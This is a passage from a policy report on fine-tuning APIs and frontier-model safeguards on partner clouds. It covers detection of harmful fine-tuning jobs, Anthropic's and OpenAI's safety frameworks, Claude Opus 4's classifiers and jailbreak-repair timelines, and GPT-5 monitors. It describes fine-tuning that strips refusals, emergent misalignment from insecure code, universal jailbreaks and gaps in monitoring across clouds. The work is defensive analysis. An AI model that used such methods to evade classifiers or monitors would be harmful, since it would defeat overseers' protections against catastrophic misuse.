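### Why reading each example is not enough

A filter on training data checks each example for harmful content, but the model learns from what the examples have in common, which may not be visible in any one of them. A reviewer would have no reason to reject a single program with a security hole, since that is a common mistake, but a model trained on six thousand of them, all delivered without a warning, learns a pattern. The rejection message that OpenAI sent to customers referred to "too many examples" in breach of its policies, but even that is a count of individual verdicts,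 which is zero if every example passes.

The same limitation causes the reverse error. Ayala's violent examples were meant to teach a model to recognise violence, but a filter that judges each line separately cannot detect the purpose of the whole set.

Davies, Winsor, Korbak and colleagues (2025) argued in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that any defence which judges training data or answers one item at a time has a basic weakness that better filters will not fix.

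Testing the finished model avoids part of this problem because it measures behaviour directly, whatever in the data caused it. It can also catch accidents, such as refusals weakened by fine-tuning on Alpaca, whose data is harmless both line by line and as a whole. But it finds only the behaviours the tester thinks to check. Azure's 2025 test covered four categories of content, which did not include hidden security holes or help with biological weapons.

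Monitoring a model in use covers real prompts, including any phrase that triggers behaviour the tester never saw. But it starts only after the model has begun answering people, and it works much better with stored conversations, which Bedrock did not keep and some Azure customers had arranged not to have stored.

### Detecting harmful jobs

A reviewer who can examine both the training data and the resulting model should do better than any one of these checks. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) built such a reviewer from a language model in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. Their agent could inspect the training data and question the model before and after tuning, then give the fine-tuning job a risk score. They ran it more than 1,400 times on models tuned with eight published attacks and on five harmlessly tuned models. With its best set of tools, it detected 56.2%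 of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Some of the attacks it detected had passed both content moderation and ordinary safety tests.

A detector that finds more than half of the attacks is useful, but when attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged jobs are harmless. If one job in a thousand is harmful, then out of 100,000 jobs the auditor would flag 56 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly 19 of every 20 flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. A provider could sensibly send the flagged jobs to a human reviewer or run a longer test, but it could hardly ban the customers.

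The auditor could do worse or better in a real service than in the experiment. Five harmless models are a small sample of what customers do, and unusual but legitimate data, like Ayala's, might raise more false alarms. But a provider has information the auditor lacked, such as who the customer is and what else the account has done. Harmless jobs that slightly weakened a model's safety remained difficult for the auditor to judge.

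In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how training would change a model's character before any training took place. They found directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery or making things up, and measured how far a training set would push the model along each one. The measurements tracked the changes in character after training and identified problematic data that a language model used as a filter had missed. This is close to the missing check on a whole dataset, but the tests used small open models with seven or eight billion weights. A provider would also need access to the model's internals, which developers have and a cloud company hosting the weights could in principle have.

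Other researchers have tried to make safeguards survive training. Qi, Panda, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Whether the model begins with an apology or with agreement determines whether it goes on to refuse or help. They changed the training objective to penalise large shifts in those first tokens while leaving later ones free to change. On a small Llama 2 model trained on harmful examples, about 5% of harmful requests succeeded, against 89% with normal fine-tuning. Performance on useful tasks fell little. A provider can impose this objective because it runs the training, and the customer cannot switch it off. The method is aimed at preserving refusals, however, and the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests while misbehaving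 in other ways.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had some success with that second problem in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to realign a model that narrow training had misaligned. A fine-tuning service could in principle add this training to every job. But researchers had misaligned these models on purpose and in known ways, so it remains unclear how well the repair would hold if a customer kept training the model afterwards.

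### What the provider still controls

The Stanford HAI brief argued that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. The comparison is fair for refusals, which a customer can remove in both cases. It is less fair for everything else, because the provider of a closed model keeps the weights. The provider can suspend a tuned model the day it learns of a problem, and retiring the base model removes every copy built on it, whereas nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

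The provider can also screen use of the fine-tuned copy with real-time classifiers, like those that Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes for Claude Opus 4. Fine-tuning the main model would not change the classifiers, so a customer who removed every refusal would still have to get past them. This is probably the best reply to Qi's result. But Anthropic deliberately limited its classifiers to biological weapons at first, because broader ones would flag more legitimate work. They would not detect a security hole in a program or bad financial advice. Azure's default filters are broader, but customers can loosen them with Microsoft's approval.

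Providers can limit fine-tuning to customers they know. This would make it much harder for an attacker with a stolen card and ten harmful examples to get started. A company with a contract and a reputation to protect has reasons not to misuse the service, and it may have legal duties of its own if it modifies a model substantially. But vetting doesn't prevent accidents. A bank that trains a model on its customer service records can weaken the model's refusals as easily as anyone else, so providers still need to test the finished model even when they know the customer.

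### What customers can tune in late 2026

In 2026 OpenAI began closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform, according to its *Deprecations* page. From 7 May, organisations that had never used the platform could not start using it. From 2 July, OpenAI also excluded organisations that had sent no request to a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027. The page gives no reason for the closure, so it is not evidence that OpenAI had lost confidence in its checks.

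The tuned models are being retired along with their base models. OpenAI scheduled tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for removal on 23 October 2026. It will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last customers lose the ability to train tuned models.

Microsoft kept fine-tuning open for longer on some of the same models. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on its Foundry blog, it promised existing customers that they could train those two models until at least the end of September 2026 and use the results until 31 March 2027 (davevoutila, 2026). As of June, Microsoft planned to retire the GPT-4.1 family's base models on 14 October. Training on them was to end then, and the tuned copies were to run for another year. The newest OpenAI model on Microsoft's list of tunable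 models was GPT-5. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 had left preview, but only for customers it approves.

On Bedrock, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku for one American region in July 2026, but the entry was out of date. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, the model entered legacy status there on 10 March, which stops new fine-tuning jobs, and reached its end of life on 10 September. No later Claude model replaced it on the list. Meta's Llama 3.2 models were gone by July, and Llama 3.1 and 3.3 closed to new jobs on 30 September. That left mostly Amazon's own Nova models, with a few others open to reinforcement fine-tuning, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B in AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

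| Service | Models | Method | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own API | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions | Mainly supervised | Active existing customers only; new jobs end 6 January 2027 |
| Azure | GPT-5 | Reinforcement | Approved customers only |
| Azure | GPT-4.1 family | Supervised or preference | Training due to end 14 October 2026; tuned copies run for a further year |
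| Azure | Ministral 3B, Qwen 32B, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b | Supervised | In public preview as of May 2026 |
| Bedrock | Nova Micro, Lite, Pro and 2 Lite | Supervised; reinforcement for 2 Lite | Open |
| Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Supervised | Withdrawn |

Google Cloud offered supervised tuning of its Gemini 2.5 models in 2025. When OpenAI's models arrived on Bedrock in April 2026, AWS did not say whether customers could fine-tune them. Microsoft is moving towards closer oversight of customers who fine-tune. Its *Frontier Tuning* (2026) introduced a service in June that applies reinforcement learning to a business's own data and processes, inside that business's compliance boundary. During the private preview, customers could get the service only through Microsoft's engineers.

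## What safety frameworks promised for partners' systems, 2023 to 2025

Cloud companies wrote their own rules for monitoring and fine-tuning, while Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in which they promised to have certain protections in place before releasing a dangerous model. Both companies' models also ran on clouds they did not operate. The wording of the promises determined how far they applied to a partner's servers, and both companies changed that wording between 2023 and 2025.

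The frameworks mainly cover very large harms. In 2025 OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic had used similar figures in 2023. Ordinary fraud, such as phishing with Claude on Bedrock, falls under the usage policy instead.

### Anthropic's contract clause of 2023

Anthropic's (2023) first Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2 and similar models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

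Anthropic committed, at every AI Safety Level (ASL), to requiring distribution partners to follow its safety protocols whenever they were "using or licensing Anthropic AI systems." It also said it would check distribution contracts against the ASL system, and that each contract had to include a mechanism holding the partner's use of the models to the same or similar safety measures as Anthropic's own.

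This is the firmest promise about partners that either company made in these years, but "similar" left room for judgement. The stated purpose was to address catastrophic risks, so a partner could still handle spam or fraud in its own way. It is also unclear whether the "partner's use" included use by the partner's customers, although the word "licensing" suggests that Anthropic had resale in mind.

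Anthropic also said that its own app, its API and its distribution partners all used a classifier to identify harmful prompts and answers. For ASL-3 models, it planned to have prompts and answers kept for at least 30 days, in some cases by customers in their own cloud accounts. That would have suited Bedrock, but someone would have had to make customers turn on Bedrock's optional logging. No Claude model reached ASL-3 while this version was in force, so Anthropic and AWS never had to decide who would do that.

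In return, Anthropic promised partners that if it ever paused the development of more powerful models, it would work to ensure they kept access to the ones they already had.

### The third-party criteria of 2024 and 2025

In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in October 2024, Anthropic (2024) replaced most of its specific ASL-3 measures with outcomes it would have to demonstrate. It later explained that this let it adapt its safeguards more flexibly as it learned more about the risks. Version 2.2 (Anthropic, 2025) kept the same wording on partners and was in force from May 2025 until a new version (Anthropic, 2026) replaced it in February 2026.

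Version 2.2 sets seven criteria for deploying an ASL-3 model. Anthropic must work out how attackers might misuse the model and build several layers of defence. It must show through red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards, that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent and seriously dangerous help from any generally accessible system. It must also fix jailbreaks quickly, monitor whether the safeguards are working, and set conditions for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards. The last criterion, "Third-party environments", requires Anthropic to document how all relevant models will meet the other six, even in a partner's environment "that may have a different set of safeguards". A separate ASL-3 standard for protecting the weights from theft ends with the same requirement.

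Anthropic must document how models on a partner's systems will meet the criteria, and it must restrict deployment if it cannot show this. A written explanation is therefore not enough if the partner's safeguards are too weak to meet the criteria. In practice, those safeguards may differ from Anthropic's as long as they pass the same tests.

The ASL-3 criteria would have been hard to meet on a platform like Bedrock as it stood in 2024. Refusal training is built into the weights, but AWS would have had to run classifiers strong enough to meet them. The criteria on repairing jailbreaks and on monitoring both mention "any necessary retention of logs", and AWS stored no text. Anthropic would have had to argue that logs were unnecessary there, or that other evidence, such as reports from outside testers, could replace them. Anthropic would also have decided for itself whether that argument was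 good enough.

Outsiders would have seen little of the reasoning. Anthropic puts it in a Safeguards Report, which goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. They share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, and the public gets a summary. Anthropic also promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. The reviewer could confirm that a document about partners existed without learning whether the classifier on Bedrock worked as well as the one on Anthropic's API.

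The security criterion matters because a cloud company that runs the model holds a copy of the weights. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic stopped requiring the ASL-3 standard to protect against theft by "sophisticated insiders", arguing that the threats behind ASL-3 did not warrant it. It defined these as insiders who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. If the same definition applies at a partner, the standard does not require protection against the cloud engineers who maintain the servers on which Claude runs.

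Version 2.2 no longer contains Anthropic's public commitment to bind partners by contract, though the contracts may well have kept their binding terms. It instead has the Responsible Scaling Officer review major contracts, meaning deployment partnerships, "for consistency with this policy".

The new criteria also applied to fewer models. The contract clause had covered every safety level, but the third-party criteria covered only ASL-3. Anthropic first applied that standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and listed measures for each criterion. For the seven months before that, every Claude model was at ASL-2, a standard that calls for refusal training, automated detection and enforcement of the usage policy but does not mention partners.

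Anthropic had a reasonable argument for asking less at ASL-2. Before keeping a model at that level, it had to test a version without refusal training, using methods available to a realistic attacker, such as fine-tuning and expert prompting, and show that the model still fell short of the dangerous capabilities. If the test is sound, a copy that loses its safeguards on a partner's platform still poses little catastrophic risk. But the argument depends on the test, and Anthropic admitted that it was very difficult to estimate how much later modifications might add to a model's abilities.

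### Anthropic's clauses on fine-tuning

The ASL-2 standard in version 2.2 requires fine-tuning products to filter the customer's data for harmful content and to run automated tests that check that training has not weakened the model's harmlessness. Anthropic allows a very small number of exceptions, negotiated case by case, for extremely low-risk uses that involve company personnel. It attached a similar exception to its classifiers in 2023.

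The clause does not specify whether Anthropic or Amazon has to run these checks. Customers could fine-tune Claude only on Bedrock, where Amazon did the training. Elsewhere in the policy Anthropic refers to "our own finetuning products", and it is debatable whether Amazon's service was one of them. The protection would have been almost pointless, though, if it did not cover Bedrock.

Anthropic was stricter about fine-tuning at ASL-3. In 2023 it required expert red-teaming of every form in which it offered a model, including a fine-tuning API, and the testers had to find no practically important catastrophic misuse. By version 2.2 it dealt with fine-tuning in a footnote to the red-teaming criterion, warning that the tests may be "difficult or impossible" to pass if it releases the weights or gives untrusted users unmoderated fine-tuning access, because fine-tuning can probably remove safeguards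 easily. Qi and colleagues' experiment with ten harmful examples supports that warning. In effect, Anthropic could hardly let anonymous customers fine-tune an ASL-3 model, but it left room for moderated access and for customers it trusted.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no clause on special model versions for governments. The closest provision is its criterion on trusted users, who may get a model with fewer safeguards if other controls provide equivalent assurance. Anthropic's examples of such controls include vetting, monitoring, stored logs and incident response plans. On an air-gapped network, the operator or the agency would have to do much of this work.

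### OpenAI's frameworks

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023, when Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI rated the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It promised to deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, was medium or lower. It defined deployment as "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact", which is broad enough to include sales through Azure.

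OpenAI's framework mentions partners once, at the end of a list of possible safeguards that includes "alerting distribution partners". It does not explain what a partner should do after an alert. It also does not mention the joint Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft had described two months earlier, though the board may have continued alongside the framework.

OpenAI promised to rate the remaining risk by testing a model with its safeguards in place. But on Azure, those safeguards included Microsoft's own filters and reviews, which were weaker for some customers than for others. OpenAI did not say whether these differences required a separate rating.

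In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four risk levels with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. It tracked capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model that reached High without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework did not mention Azure, other hosts or government versions.

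A partner's platform could still come under the 2025 framework indirectly. OpenAI applies the framework to any significant change in how an existing model is deployed if the change means the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply and the model could plausibly reach a threshold. OpenAI's examples include enabling fine-tuning and releasing the weights. Putting a model behind another company's filters and monitoring could reasonably count too. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

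Most fine-tuned models do not get a new review. OpenAI explains in a footnote that a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. At the time, OpenAI considered all its models to be below that threshold. Anthropic reasons similarly for ASL-2 that removing a model's refusals should not enable it to provide catastrophic help if it could not do so before. OpenAI's footnote would probably have covered the GPT-4o that Betley and colleagues tuned on insecure code, since its behaviour got worse but its capabilities had not obviously grown.

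OpenAI can defend deploying a model rated High with one or more of three claims: that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from it, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. Refusals trained into the weights support the first claim wherever the model runs. The other two depend on whoever holds the logs and checks the accounts, which on Azure was Microsoft. OpenAI could therefore have required Microsoft to monitor for these dangers, or decided that the model's own resistance was enough.

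OpenAI also expected most deployments to need few new safeguards, because it would reuse many from earlier ones. That is realistic for a new ChatGPT feature, but less so for a cloud platform that runs its own monitoring.

Critics thought the 2025 framework left OpenAI too much freedom in general. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised its clearer structure but objected that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins et al., 2025) compared what the framework permits with what it claims, and concluded that controlling AI risks takes more than industry self-regulation.

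Both criticisms apply even more strongly to partners' platforms. OpenAI promises a result, so in principle the promise applies wherever OpenAI deploys a model. But without a measure of "sufficiently", an outsider could hardly show that OpenAI had broken the promise on Azure. Anthropic's criteria are easier to check in principle, because each one requires Anthropic to demonstrate something specific.

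The table compares the four texts.

| Framework | Partners' platforms | Fine-tuning | Whose models it covers | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0, September 2023 | Contracts must bind partners to the same or similar measures | Filter data and test the tuned model; at ASL-3, red-team the fine-tuning service | Anthropic's | A binding mechanism in partners' contracts |
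| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | At ASL-3, document how models meet the criteria in partners' environments | Filter data and test the tuned model, with negotiated exceptions; at ASL-3, open access may make red-teaming impossible to pass | Anthropic's | Documentation of how models will meet the criteria |
| OpenAI, beta, December 2023 | "Alerting distribution partners", as one possible safeguard | Used in OpenAI's own testing | OpenAI's | A result: risk of medium or lower after safeguards |
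| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Not mentioned | Can trigger a review; tuned versions of models below High are usually exempt | OpenAI's | A result: safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm |

### When the host's framework covers only its own models

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a framework for their own models. Amazon and Google host Claude but also train their own models, Nova and Gemini. If Amazon's framework covers only the models Amazon trains, it would apply to Nova on Bedrock but not to Claude on the same service. Claude would then be covered only by Anthropic's framework, although Anthropic does not run the servers.

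The host might loosen a filter for a large customer, connect the model to a new tool or stop keeping certain logs. If it had trained the model itself, its own framework might call for a review of the change. For another company's model, only the developer's framework could require a review, and the developer might never hear of the change. The developer knows from its capability tests what the model can do, but the host is the one that knows how customers are using it.

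The hosts' own abuse monitoring still gave some protection, but it screened for broad categories of harmful content. A host would probably need the developer's classifier or advice to recognise a dangerous series of questions about growing a virus.

Anthropic's 2023 contract clause addressed this problem because a partner that agreed to similar measures would be bound by contract with Anthropic to take them. Under the later criteria, Anthropic has to find out what the partner does and judge whether it is enough. The difference would matter most if Anthropic could not adequately protect an ASL-3 model, because version 2.2 would then require it to withdraw the model and offer a less capable one. Anthropic can do that itself on its own API, but on Bedrock, AWS would have to act, and the policy no longer promises a contract that obliges AWS to do so.

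## Claude Opus 4 and its safeguards on several clouds, May 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under its ASL-3 standard, so it was the first test of the criterion on partners' environments. Anthropic offered the model through its Claude.ai app and its own API, and through two other companies' platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standard to Opus 4 as a precaution and kept the option of lifting it later. The model had done clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection, but it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

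### What Anthropic said about partners' platforms

Anthropic's report accompanying the release listed its measures for partners' environments: real-time classifiers "consistent across environments", uniform access controls, and a bug bounty and threat intelligence that do not depend on the environment. It also said that offline monitoring and rapid repair of jailbreaks covered all environments "with some technical implementation differences". A longer companion, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), adds only that Anthropic has supporting documentation, which it is keeping confidential.

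The bug bounty and the threat intelligence need the least from a cloud provider. Under the bug bounty, Anthropic paid outside testers between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. For threat intelligence, it hired firms to search forums and black markets for such methods.

Anthropic trained the classifiers on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless requests. "Consistent" most naturally means that Opus 4 had the same classifiers on Bedrock and Vertex AI as on Anthropic's API. That would be much stronger protection than Bedrock's general abuse detection of 2024. But Anthropic did not say whether every platform received each new version at the same time.

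Under Anthropic's access controls, an organisation with a legitimate need, such as a biology laboratory, can get an exemption from some of the classifiers after Anthropic checks its identity, security and record of following the usage policy. Anthropic then monitors the organisation's use of the model and can switch the classifiers back on. On Bedrock, AWS would probably have had to supply much of the compliance record and do much of the monitoring.

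Offline monitoring is the hardest safeguard to move to a platform that stores no text. Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring was "subject to retention and privacy constraints". The "implementation differences" might mean that a slower, more accurate classifier checked each conversation just after the answer and only its score was kept, or they might mean much weaker monitoring.

Anthropic had a fair reason for confidentiality, since a description of AWS's and Google's defences could help attackers. But without one, outsiders cannot judge how large the differences were. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* noted that Congress had not regulated frontier AI, which made Anthropic's policy one of the few constraints on any AI company. No federal rule for such models therefore required Anthropic to share the document with anyone.

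### Protecting the weights on partners' servers

Anthropic was firmer about theft. Partners "must implement equivalent security controls", and Anthropic named these:

- multi-factor authentication and role-based access, so that a stolen password is not enough and staff can reach only what their job requires
- review of code changes by more than one person
- integrity verification, which detects tampering with software or files
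- logical separation of the model from other systems
- protections against insider threats
- audit logs and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in
- approval controls on access to model deployments

Most of these measures are ordinary practice at a large cloud company, so AWS and Google probably had little to add. The list omits the measure Anthropic considered its most unusual, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a thief who can copy them only slowly has a good chance of being caught. Anthropic's list may be incomplete, and "equivalent" could cover such a limit, but it would be harder to enforce on cloud servers, which send out large amounts of data all day.

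### Why Anthropic thought the safeguards were enough

In its case for Opus 4, Anthropic assumed that someone with a basic scientific education would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. This person would need a universal jailbreak that keeps working without making the answers worse, rather than a trick that works once. Anthropic judged that the attacker would most likely find one on the internet, where such methods were already available for models without classifiers.

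Anthropic therefore had to show that strong public jailbreaks would be rare and short-lived. Its first evidence that they would be rare came from a public contest with an earlier set of classifiers, which guarded against chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first question, four got past them on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. Anthropic then compared the classifiers it planned to release with an earlier system, using attacks from its bug bounty that had extracted at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of these attacks, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system. Anthropic also used known jailbreak techniques to disguise 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 test cases, and the new classifiers blocked 99.7% of them.

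These tests used known attacks, and attackers adapt. Anthropic also warned that the classifiers in production might be easier to beat than those in the contest, because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests.

Anthropic also had some evidence that a guarded model gives poor help even when jailbroken. It asked 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology, in three groups of eight, to plan how to obtain a dangerous virus. The group with a guarded model and a working jailbreak did no better than the group with only internet search, while the group with an unrestricted model did significantly better. With groups this small, the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and Anthropic cautioned against assuming that every jailbreak degrades answers this much.

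To show that jailbreaks would be short-lived, Anthropic tested how well its classifiers learn from an attack. It split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date and had a language model write variations on the older attacks. It then retrained a classifier on these variations and tested it on the newer attacks. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, so retraining also protects against many attacks that nobody has tried yet. However, the retrained classifier was more likely to block harmless questions, and the share it wrongly blocked in a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

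Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but putting it into production could take days. Anthropic expected most repairs to take one to ten days overall. From this it estimated that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

These figures date from May 2025 and reflect that year's classifiers and attackers, so they do not measure how well Anthropic protects its current models.

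### What happens if one cloud is slower

The one-in-five-to-ten estimate depends on how often strong jailbreaks appear and how long each one lasts. If repairs don't overlap, the share of days on which a jailbreak works is the repair time divided by the interval between jailbreaks. To keep exposure to one day in five, strong jailbreaks must appear no more than once every 50 days if repairs take ten days, or once every five days if repairs take one day.

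Anthropic gave one estimate for all platforms, but deployment is the slowest part of a repair, and each host has to do it on its own systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong jailbreak appears every 30 days. If Anthropic repairs its own API in 3 days, the API is exposed 1 day in 10, which fits the estimate. If a cloud provider tests every update itself and takes 12 days to install it, that cloud is exposed 4 days in 10.

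An attacker can choose which platform to use, so the average exposure across platforms understates the risk. If the slow cloud carried a tenth of all Claude traffic, the average weighted by traffic would be only 13 days in 100, but anyone who can open an account on the slow cloud gets 40 days in 100. The attacker would also get twelve days of uninterrupted help instead of three, which matters if the project needs weeks of advice.

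A cloud provider could be slow to adopt a new classifier for ordinary reasons. Engineers responsible for a bank's service will want to test it before it goes live, especially when the last one blocked more legitimate biology requests. Customers notice such errors. Anthropic's help page for a later model, *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, warned that encoded text and even the identifiers programmers use for versions of their code could trigger the classifiers. It suggested retrying blocked requests with the older Claude Sonnet 4.

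The example would fail if Anthropic updated the classifiers centrally. A partner's platform could load each new version automatically, so that every customer got the repair at about the same time. Anthropic could also run the classifier itself for every platform, but it would then receive customers' text, which AWS had promised Bedrock customers not to share. "Consistent across environments" may well describe automatic loading. Repair times for Bedrock and Vertex AI would settle the matter, but Anthropic published none.

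The example would also be weaker if the cloud host blocked the jailbreak. AWS or Google could filter out the published prompt within hours, suspend accounts that use it, or take the model offline until the new classifier is ready. A simple text filter is easy to evade by rewording the prompt, but it would stop people who only copy prompts from forums, and Anthropic's estimate is mainly about public jailbreaks.

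A classifier can also stop working. Anthropic said it would treat any period when its output classifiers were down and the model still answered harmful questions as somewhat worse than a period with a universal jailbreak. It did not count outages in which the model returned an error instead. On Bedrock, AWS ran the inference stack, so it decided what happened to a request when the classifier failed to respond.

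### Checks for inconsistencies and new forms of access

Anthropic promised to look for this kind of gap. It would keep an inventory of its deployed models across "surfaces", assess whether it could still provide classifiers, access controls, offline monitoring and rapid response, and keep testing whether the safeguards performed consistently from one product surface to another. Anthropic uses the term "access surfaces" for all four routes to Opus 4, including Bedrock and Vertex AI, so the promise appears to cover the clouds.

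Anthropic can easily do part of this from outside by opening an ordinary Bedrock account, sending it the harmful test prompts it sends to its own API and comparing how many get through. It could repeat the test after every repair to find out how long each cloud takes. Testing the monitoring and account enforcement is harder, because Anthropic would have to wait to see whether AWS noticed the account. Such checks also matter beyond the big clouds, since Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that some contractor platforms had no classifiers.

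If the checks found a change that could materially weaken the safety argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. That is much longer than the one to ten days that repairs take. In the invented example, Anthropic would have the full 30 days to correct a problem on the slow cloud, which has twelve days of exposure.

The same officer must also consider the safeguards before Anthropic releases a significantly different model, puts an existing one on a new surface, or offers a new form of access that makes safeguards harder to enforce, such as fine-tuning. Adding Opus 4 to another cloud or letting Bedrock customers fine-tune it would therefore have called for a review. Anthropic specified what the officer must consider but did not require the review to reach a particular result.

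### What OpenAI and Google said

OpenAI reached the same point that summer with ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It was OpenAI's first release with High biological capability. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), two monitors covered all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model decided whether the user could safely see the answer. OpenAI ran the product itself, so these safeguards did not have to work on a partner's servers.

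Three weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5, the first model it treated as High in biology that developers could use through its API. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the same two monitors on all production traffic of the main reasoning model and its smaller version. OpenAI also added a field called "safety_identifier", which lets a company that builds on the API tell OpenAI which of its users sent a request. OpenAI could then hold back answers to a suspicious user or ban them without cutting off the whole company. It did not store answers for customers with zero data retention, but it still screened those answers for dangerous biology and could act on what it found. A partner's platform that keeps no text could in principle do the same.

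Microsoft's *GPT-5 in Azure AI Foundry* announced that this model was generally available on Azure too. OpenAI's account of the biology safeguards described the company's own API in detail and did not mention Azure. "All production traffic" might mean only OpenAI's own services, or it might include Azure, in which case Microsoft would have been running OpenAI's monitors or something equivalent.

The difference could matter because GPT-5's refusals were not sufficient alone. On a set of hard prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the reasoning model responded safely 92.1% of the time, leaving the monitors to block the unsafe responses. OpenAI also hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to attack the model through its API. In about 380 hours they reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Three contained information that OpenAI thought practically useful for weapons, and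 it said the monitor would have blocked those.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found one jailbreak that got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI was patching it and said that, in practice, anyone developing it would have set off many alerts and eventually lost their account. For an Azure customer, whether that would happen depended on Microsoft. In September, OpenAI extended the safeguards to its coding model, according to its *GPT-5-Codex System Card*.

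Google had less need to make a promise about partners because it owned both the model and the cloud. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, reported that the model had reached an early warning threshold for CBRN weapons and that Google could not yet rule out that it had reached the dangerous capability level itself. Google launched the model with extra protections, including an automated offline monitor, human review of whatever the monitor flagged, and the option to disable accounts. An unpublished internal safety case supported the decision.

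Google also released Deep Think in stages. According to Kerner in TechTarget, subscribers to Google's most expensive consumer plan got it first in the Gemini app, only trusted testers had API access, and Vertex AI was to follow later. This gave Google time to test the safeguards on a service it fully controlled. In the model card, Google did not distinguish between the app, the API and Vertex AI.

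Google later concluded that Deep Think had not reached the dangerous level after all. Its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, did not even reach the warning threshold for CBRN weapons under a revised framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that Google kept protections in place as a precaution, but again does not distinguish between Google's services when describing them. On Vertex AI, Google's abuse rules at the time exempted customers who paid by invoice from prompt logging, so human reviewers there may have had no logged prompts to read unless Google made an exception for its most capable models.

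## Stolen accounts and the reach of misuse reports, 2024 to 2026

The safeguards around Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 relied partly on finding an abuser and closing the account, which is much harder when the abuser is using someone else's account. Since 2024, criminals have stolen credentials from companies that use AI models, both on cloud platforms and on developers' own services, and sold the access. Most of the public evidence comes from a Microsoft lawsuit, a few security companies and developers' threat reports.

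### Storm-2139 and the stolen Azure keys

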